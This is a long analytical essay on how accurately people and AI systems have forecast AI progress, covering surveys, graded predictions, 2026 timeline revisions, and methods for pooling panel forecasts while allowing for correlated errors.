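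Katja Grace and colleagues have been surveying AI researchers since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave unaided machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 50 percent date had been 2060 in the previous survey, so it moved 13 years closer in 14 months.

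The answers also depend heavily on wording. When the researchers asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50 percent date was 2116, down from 2164 in the previous survey. Machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap between the task and occupation dates suggests that many respondents had no settled view. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, noted that individuals also disagreed a lot.

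Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved the same way. In 2020, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, roughly 50 years away. By the end of 2024, the median date was around 2031.

Neither forecast has an outcome yet, so neither can get a Brier score. Still, the predicted date in a well-calibrated forecast should move later about as often as it moves earlier. If it keeps moving earlier, the forecasters have probably been too slow to believe the evidence. This isn't conclusive, because one large surprise, such as ChatGPT's release between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, could account for most of the movement.

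### Enthusiasts got 2025 mostly right

The people who best predicted AI systems' test scores weren't trained forecasters or senior specialists. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people, mostly followers of a website called the AI Digest, made in a survey about a year ahead. Most had a little experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

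| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
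| Americans naming technology as the main national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open.

FrontierMath scores allow a rough comparison with the expert panel. In August 2025 Todd forecast a score of 32 percent for the end of 2026, and he says he was more optimistic than most. The AI Digest's respondents had already correctly forecast 40 percent for the end of 2025. By September 2026 the score was 94 percent.

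They were less good at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their forecast of the three companies' revenue was about half the actual amount, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Many respondents also seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure, about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, gives only $19 billion. Public concern about technology rose far less than they expected.

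Three of the survey's questions asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for a model. Respondents gave 60 percent for computer security, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50 percent every time. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models could help people who know little biology.

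People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance. In the tournament, too, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be this century. A good record of predicting next year's test scores is therefore little help in deciding whom to believe about the longer term.

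### Insiders, and forecasts that came too early

Staff at AI companies might foresee surprises because they see models months before anyone else, but they also sell those models. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks well-known public predictions and had settled five by September.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Hit |
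| Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer: radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Missed |

These results may look dreadful partly because the site picks out the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be worse than average. Grading them as hits and misses also hides how late they were. Todd suggests that someone who read "six months" from a company head as six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Hinton's 2016 prediction was much further off, as hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later.

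Forecasters who publish a fixed set of predictions every year are easier to judge. The State of AI Report, an investor's yearly review, graded two of its ten predictions from 2025 as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. One miss was a forecast that a big retailer would make more than 5 percent of its online sales through AI agents that shop for people.

The most detailed early forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. The team said 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimate was somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measures that could be checked were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to around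 75 percent.

The scenario predicted progress too early on most measures, but it was still closer than most forecasts. However, it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, predicting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests and mathematics. The forecasts that expected change too soon were mostly about AI's effect on jobs, shopping and public opinion. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. AI revenue is the main exception to this pattern, since even the enthusiasts underestimated it. A source that predicted benchmark scores well may therefore be a poor guide to AI's effects on work.

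### Extending the trend

Nobody in the tournament clearly beat simple trend extrapolation, but that method still requires the forecaster to choose a scale and a starting point. Todd says he treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to one from 10 to 12, when a rise from 10 to 20 would have been a better comparison. He also couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new trends.

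FrontierMath shows how much the starting point matters. Odds are a convenient scale for a test score, because extending them can never produce more than 100 percent. A score of 40.7 percent at the end of 2025 is odds of 0.69 (0.407/0.593). With *g* for the growth in the odds over the past year and *t* for the number of years ahead:

future odds = current odds × *g*ᵗ

If the trend starts from o3's 24 percent at the end of 2024, the odds grew 2.2-fold in a year. At that rate, they would reach about 1.2 nine months later, a score of 55 percent. If the trend starts from the 2 percent that models scored just before o3, the odds grew 34-fold, and the forecast is about 90 percent. The actual score in September 2026 was 94 percent. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have defended either starting point, depending on whether they saw o3 as a single jump or part of the trend.

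### The surprises of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The table shows several earlier forecasts listed by Todd beside the panel's.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
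|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 for a problem of this kind |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | July 2025 | Predicted the advance |
| Median expert on the LEAP panel | August–September 2025 | 60% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |

The researchers' median was about 28 years too late. The panel's 60 percent looks much better, but it covers 15 years, and the event happened within about a year. If the median expert thought the chance was the same every year, 60 percent over 15 years implies about 6 percent for the first year. Most of the experts probably expected the chance to rise over time, which would make that figure lower still.

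Schmidt deserves credit for a public prediction that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". But, like Michael Moore in 2016, he can be judged on only one striking success.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved the next month. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Many other results in computer science relied on it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI released its AI's refutation on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. An internal model at Anthropic had found its own algorithm ten days earlier.

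To foresee AI refuting the hypothesis, a forecaster had to expect AI to become good at mathematics and also think the hypothesis might be false. Suppose someone gave the hypothesis a 10 percent chance of being false, and gave AI a 20 percent chance of finding a refutation by the end of 2026 if one existed. The combined chance is only 2 percent, even though 20 percent would have been a bold forecast about AI. Forecasts about Millennium problems are therefore only an indirect test of who could have foreseen the refutation.

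ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning puzzles, is a purer test of expectations about AI. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

One way to forecast scores on the new test is to extrapolate from the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it in May 2025, and Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026, so the odds of a correct answer grew about 740-fold in 18 months. At the same pace, a score of 1 percent on the new test in March would have become about 16 percent by November. That is far short of 70 percent, even with results nobody had in March. Someone extrapolating the trend would also have been surprised, though less so than someone who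 expected the test to stay difficult for years.

AI models had probably also caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench, another of the institute's projects, compares the two on questions about real events. The superforecasters last gave their own forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on an estimate of how they would do now. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported that Nate Silver had said models would take 10 to 15 years to draw level, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two.

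Superforecasters had been asked about this in the panel's fifth wave. When the institute published a summary of their answers in February 2026, their company, Good Judgment, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word for them. If Good Judgment is right, superforecasters were probably too slow on this question as well.

### How many separate tests there have been

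Most of the surprises happened because models improved faster from 2024 onwards than they had before. Any source that tended to predict rapid progress would have done well on nearly every question, so ten questions about different tests of the same models may provide little more information than one or two.

The forecasters also overlap. Todd sits on the expert panel. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project, which published it, helped write Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey. Many of these people also follow the same charts from METR and Epoch AI, so their agreement adds little evidence.

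Looking only at surprises also favours the optimists, because people remember a medal that AI won earlier than expected better than a shopping agent that arrived later than expected. The tournament probably offers the fairest comparison, since the institute fixed its questions in 2022 and has scored all that have come due. Its specialists gave the AI results higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, but were no more accurate overall. A reader can reasonably give specialists and recent trends somewhat more weight than superforecasters when predicting the next AI test score, but the record doesn't support doing so for AI's effects on society.

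### Who changed their dates in 2026, and why

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough to show when they changed. The table uses three of its milestones. An *automated coder* is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than the top human experts at virtually every task.

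| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, and give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

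The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the method more than the dates. The forecasts had relied on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would amount to full automation, so the update added estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers and of AI companies' revenue.

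The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, say the biggest reason was a report from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

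This surprised the optimists too. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4 percent. Few others had recorded forecasts of anything similar. METR (2025) had run a pilot survey on how AI might speed up its own development, but it included only eight specialists and ten superforecasters.

How far the dates should move depends on how much one trusts METR's estimate. One way to get an acceleration of 1.7 is to attribute 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range, which would hardly have been surprising, and 2.4 at the high end.

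A low prior probability matters here as well. Suppose METR would report a doubling in 70 percent of cases where the acceleration was that large, and in 10 percent of cases where it was smaller. Such a report would then raise the probability of a doubling from 4 percent to about 23 percent, which is still unlikely. Lifland and colleagues evidently trust the estimate more than that, or had come to doubt their model for other reasons.

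They also checked the date in several other ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing speed-up from each gain in AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
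| Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The five methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement within about 18 months is only weakly reassuring. The second is a simplified version of the first, and several use figures about Anthropic from METR or from the company itself. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, most of these dates will be too early. However, all but the first method leave out the further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late.

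Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, amid evidence that AI is speeding up research. If Sentinel was reacting to the same reports about Anthropic, its revision adds little independent support.

The forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would dominate top experts by the end of 2027. If it hasn't by then, the 35 percent forecast will score 0.12 and the 65 percent forecast 0.42. If it has, those scores will be reversed.

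## Gathering judgement about AI where data are sparse

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates in November 2026 largely because of one organisation's estimate of how fast one company was progressing. AI forecasters have no equivalent of a polling average, and many of them read the same few charts. A government or firm that needs a probability will often have to put together a panel and ask for one. Evidence from elections offers some guidance on how to do that, though it supports some of the six steps below much better than others.

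### Ask questions that resolve within months

Nobody can score a forecast that "AI will automate AI research", because two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether it had happened. The organiser should replace it with several questions that each have a date and a named source for the answer. For example, the organiser could ask how long a software task the best model will complete 80 percent of the time at the end of June, on METR's measure, or whether a particular company will advertise fewer junior programming jobs next March than it does now. In the fourth wave of LEAP, its monthly panel, the Forecasting Research Institute similarly studied whether AI would speed up its own development by asking about technology companies' valuations, hiring and infrastructure.

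The most useful questions are those on which people with different views of the larger issue disagree. Suppose those who expect AI research to be automated soon give a hiring cut a 60 percent chance, and sceptics give it 20 percent. A cut would triple the odds that the first group is right (60/20), while no cut would halve them (40/80). If both groups had said 40 percent, the result would not have helped to choose between their views.

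The election evidence for this step is strong, because people still dispute what Lichtman was forecasting and one result every four years is too little data to rank forecasters. But short-term questions are an imperfect substitute for the long-term one, since forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions in the 2022 tournament had no clear relation to their views about the rest of the century.

Questions need careful wording even when they include a date. In one LEAP question, panellists estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios for AI's progress. A panellist who is certain of moderate progress but expects only 60 percent of the others to agree will answer 60 rather than 100. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities, and corrected its report after readers objected.

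### Choose people who see different things

Staff at AI laboratories use models months before anyone else. Independent evaluators test several companies' models and don't sell any of them. Firms that use AI know whether it works for their customers, and mathematicians or biologists know which open problems in their fields look solvable. A panel drawn only from laboratories would know little about whether hospitals will buy the next model, even though it would know a lot about the model itself.

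Mixing these groups also makes forecasters' errors less correlated. Suppose errors correlate at 0.5 between people from the same kind of workplace and at 0.1 between people from different kinds. A hundred people from one kind of workplace would then give about as much information as two independent forecasters, while 25 from each of four kinds would give about as much as five.

The arithmetic is sound if the correlations are anything like that, but the evidence from elections is weaker. The gain Graefe found from adding fundamentals to polls and experts comes from only four elections, and in 2024 all of PollyVote's different kinds of source were wrong.

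Recruiting such a panel is hard. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, roughly the response rate of a modern telephone poll, while METR's own staff and their contacts replied far more often. Pollsters can weight an unrepresentative sample to match the census, but there is no comparable count of people who work with AI.

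### Ask what panellists have seen

Panellists can report on the work around them as well as predict. An organiser might ask them how many of the last ten changes to their team's shared code were written mostly by AI. This resembles the social-circle question, which asks respondents about people outside the sample. Such questions have often predicted elections better than asking people how they themselves will vote, but the neighbour polls leaned heavily towards Republicans. The election record therefore gives moderate support for asking such questions, but very little for accepting the answers without adjustment.

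Reports about AI also seem to be biased. METR (2026) has run two experiments in which programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The table compares the results with those of a later METR survey and of Anthropic's survey of its own staff, as described by The Decoder.

| Evidence | People | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, early 2025 | 16 programmers | Tasks took 19% longer (range 2% to 39% longer) |
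| Experiment from August 2025, returning programmers | 10 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| The same experiment, new programmers | 47 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| METR survey, early 2026: speed | 349 workers | 3 times as fast |
| METR survey, early 2026: value of work | 349 workers | 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on wording |
| Anthropic survey, March 2026: output | 130 staff | 4 times as much |

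The programmers in the early experiment thought AI had saved them time and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. If most users make the same mistake, surveying more of them won't correct the error.

Subtracting those 40 points from today's answers, as a forecaster subtracts the usual lean of a neighbour poll, would be unreliable because the tools have improved a great deal since. METR tried to update the measurement, but between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others wouldn't take part at all. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.) The experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most, just as a poll goes wrong when one candidate's supporters avoid it. METR thinks the real gain is probably larger than it measured, so the true gain may lie anywhere between the results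 of the experiments and those of the surveys.

The gap between speed and value in METR's survey is easier to explain. With AI, a researcher can build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken days, but nobody would have bothered to build it before. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. METR also examined the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

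Changes in people's estimates over time may be more trustworthy than the estimates themselves. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same proportion every year, the 54 percent rise from 1.3 to 2 is right even though both numbers are too high. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, so it would be better to ask the same people the same question every few months.

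Even a simple count depends on what people include. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how AI is speeding up the company's work, in June 2026. By then Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026). The company's leaders put the share above 90 percent when they included scripts and experiments (The Decoder). Months earlier, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) had quoted the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as saying that AI wrote all of his code. All three figures can be right because they cover different code. Anthropic's engineers were also producing about eight times as much code as before, but the company says this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

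METR advises laboratories to put such questions to managers, or to staff who study productivity, before individual workers. This is even closer to a social-circle question, because managers describe other people's output. METR presents the advice as promising but untested, and managers who paid for the tools may also overrate them.

### Collect the first answers separately

Herding among pollsters, as in Britain in 2015 and Australia in 2019, is good evidence for collecting panellists' estimates before they see one another's. Panellists who see the others' numbers first may also herd, and their agreement will make the panel look more certain than it should.

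When the forecasting site Metaculus compares human professionals with automated forecasters, or bots, it hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. The timing of answers also matters. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from experts, the Metaculus crowd and three AI systems. One system's forecasts date from 16 June and the crowd's from 11 August, so the crowd had eight more weeks of news.

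Discussion is still worth having afterwards, because teams that shared their reasoning in the forecasting tournaments did better than people working alone. An organiser can ask for a private forecast with reasons, circulate the reasons without names, and ask for a second private forecast. Keeping both sets lets the organiser check whether the discussion improved accuracy or only produced agreement.

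Members of a group can come to agree without becoming more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had teams of small AI models estimate quantities and then debate their answers. Three rounds of debate removed 93 percent of the spread within teams but barely changed the error that the members shared. The paper also cites an experiment with a similar result, in which people's estimates converged but did not improve.

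### Pool the answers, allowing for shared error

A panel of 100 people whose errors correlate at 0.3 counts as about three independent panellists under the formula for effective numbers, hardly more than a panel of ten with the same correlation. Lowering the correlation helps far more than adding people, since ten people whose errors correlate at 0.1 count as about five independent ones.

The panel's stated range should also be wider to allow for shared error. Suppose each panellist's date for some milestone has an error with a standard deviation of four years. The average of 100 dates would have a standard deviation of only 0.4 years if the errors were independent, but 2.2 years if they had a correlation of 0.3. Election evidence supports this step at least as well as any other in the procedure, since leaving out shared error produced the 99 percent forecasts for Clinton.

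Averaging within each group before averaging across groups keeps the group that is easiest to recruit from dominating the result. Suppose a panel has 70 laboratory staff and 10 people from each of three other groups, with the correlations used earlier (0.5 within groups, 0.1 between them). A plain average is then equivalent to about 3.2 independent forecasters, and an average of the four group averages to about 4.8. This comparison assumes that the groups are equally well informed. Laboratory staff probably deserve more than a quarter of the weight when the question is next year's test scores.

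*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, averages probabilities. The team drops the extreme answers and takes the geometric mean of the remaining odds. If five people say 2, 10, 20, 30 and 90 percent, dropping the highest and lowest leaves odds of 0.11, 0.25 and 0.43. Their geometric mean is 0.23, which is a probability of about 19 percent. A plain average of all five answers gives 30 percent.

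Trimming protects the result from careless answers, but the panellist who said 90 may have noticed something the others missed, so the organiser should ask about the reasoning before discarding the answer. Extremizing the average seems unwise for AI because many panellists will have read the same METR charts.

If a group's forecasts are known to err in one direction, the organiser can correct for it. Bright Line Watch publishes its experts' raw medians beside a version adjusted for their usual pessimism, so readers can judge the adjustment. A similar correction would raise forecasts of AI test scores, since most forecasters have guessed too low. But pollsters who corrected for the last polling error often overshot, so the adjustment should probably be smaller than the past error.

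### Score the answers and change the weights slowly

Weighting volunteers by their track records worked for Dana and colleagues because each volunteer had answered many questions. Election forecasting methods have track records too short to be weighted this way.

The 2026 midterms again tested whether selected forecasters do better. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races as of the day before the vote. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101 (lower is better). These scores count Alaska, which was still undecided, as a Democratic win, but the superforecasters would stay ahead if the Democrat lost. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat, who won, a 52 percent chance, while Polymarket gave him 43 percent.

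This evidence is encouraging but weak. Iowa, Ohio and Michigan account for almost three-quarters of the gap. In all three, the superforecasters were more favourable to the Democrat, in a year when Democrats beat their polls almost everywhere. Good Judgment also sells superforecasters' work.

A panel on AI needs to answer many questions before weights based on its members' scores are reliable. Suppose one panellist's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 225 independent questions. At twenty questions a month, that would take just under a year if the questions were independent, but questions about the same few models tend to have related outcomes, so it would take longer. It seems best to start with equal weights, adjust them gradually, and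 keep separate scores for test results, company figures and effects on society, since people who predict one well may be poor at the others.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on ordinary questions, so they could join the panel. The fairest evidence comes from tournaments in which people and bots answer at the same time. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast 297 questions on business, politics and other subjects, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus then pooled the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals; negative numbers mean the humans did better. It includes the summer results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

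| Season | Bot team's score | Clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual professionals are still slightly ahead. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus contest open to anyone. He works with a company that makes one of the leading bots, but he had written a year earlier that such systems couldn't compete.

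ForecastBench shows similar results, but its comparison is weaker. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of superforecasters from that of systems built by Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with date from 2024. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

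On the market questions, entrants also receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, checked 527 entrants in August. Of those with enough results, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median hadn't clearly beaten it either. An entrant could therefore come near the top by copying the price. If a panel already uses the market price, an AI system that mostly repeats it will add little.

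Forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions has not carried over to questions about AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced a solution in September. Combining the human and AI forecasts would not have corrected the error, because both groups had made it. Alexander also says that a year ago AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change the chance of some outcome. Governments often want answers to these questions most.

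An informal test before the midterms shows that agreement among AI systems can easily mislead. Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own model. All ten correctly predicted that the Democrats would win both chambers. Without that material, six of the ten predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. The chatbots agreed mostly because they had read the same polls. Wheeler asked for winners instead of probabilities, so the test can't show how the chatbots compare with the superforecasters or Polymarket.

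### What many similar models are worth

Asking one model the same question many times adds very little information. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent. If the errors had been independent and centred on the true value, the reduction would have been at least 74 percent. Thirty answers from the same model provided about as much information as 1.1 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models about as much as 1.65. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with groups of identical copies, but no mixture beat the single best model.

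Larger models from different companies also tend to be wrong together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 past forecasting questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Three models with errors this correlated provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in crowds.

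The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro measures error as the probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who answer 50 percent to every question have identical errors, even if they used different sources. Some of the correlation comes from events that nobody could have foreseen.

Combining a few different systems seems to help. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, though the difference could be noise. Adding weaker bots beyond ten made the team's score worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

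Weighting forecasts using past answers can also improve on a simple average. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, fitted weights for 15 models on 160 questions and tested them on 94 later ones, whose answers the models couldn't have seen in training. The weighted forecast beat every individual model and the simple averages, but the models were still less accurate than the prediction market that supplied the questions.

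Three or four good AI systems from different makers are probably enough for a panel on AI, and the organiser should treat them as one group rather than as separate panellists. People on the panel may also consult the same chatbots before answering, which would make their errors more alike. Spiro looked for such an effect on Metaculus around the launch of ChatGPT and found none, but the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. An easy precaution is to ask for private forecasts before panellists consult an AI.

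### Where the comparison with elections breaks down

Voters know how they intend to vote, and their votes decide the result, so a poll of everyone who was going to vote would match the result exactly if they all answered honestly and nobody changed their mind. Every AI researcher in the world could answer a survey honestly and still be wrong about next year's models, because no group of respondents determines what those models can do. Surveying more researchers only gives a more accurate estimate of what researchers think.

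The comparison with elections works better for the use of AI. Firms decide whether to buy it, and laboratories decide how many chips to order, so asking them about their own plans is much like asking people how they will vote. The AI Digest's respondents badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, but most were guessing what other people would buy. A survey of buyers might be more accurate.

Insiders also have more reason to slant their answers than voters, who gain almost nothing by misleading a pollster. Anthropic published its account of accelerating research while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, and called for an industry-wide pause in the same post. Evidence of rapid progress could both attract investors and strengthen the case for a pause. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that Anthropic's chief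 executive, Dario Amodei, had an incentive to suggest that his earlier prediction about code had come true.

Engineers who have used an unreleased model may have signed agreements not to describe it. If they decline to answer, the panel will over-represent people who have seen less. The organiser can limit publication to group totals and record how many people declined each question, but the panel will still miss some of what insiders know.

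Prediction markets don't require traders to explain themselves, but prices on distant events can stay wrong for years because long-dated contracts tie up money. Someone who thinks a 10-cent contract on human-level AI by 2040 is worthless must lock up 90 cents for 14 years to earn 10 cents, while a savings account paying 4 percent a year would earn about 66. If the contract is on a catastrophe, the winners may also be unable to collect.

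Prediction markets did no better than forecast models for most of the 2026 midterm campaign, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). They did better only as election day approached and the polls became out of date. For AI, too, contracts that pay out within a few months are likely to be more useful than a contract about 2040.

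Elections also end in an official count, while people can look at the same AI model and still dispute whether it has reached a milestone. Alexander complains that prediction markets are prone to people gaming the rules for settling a question. A contract on "human-level AI" is partly a bet on how a judge will read those words. A panel's organisers can name the judge in advance and ask about the same milestone under two definitions. If the median dates under the two definitions are decades apart, as they were when Grace and colleagues asked researchers about tasks and then about occupations, neither date is reliable enough to plan around.
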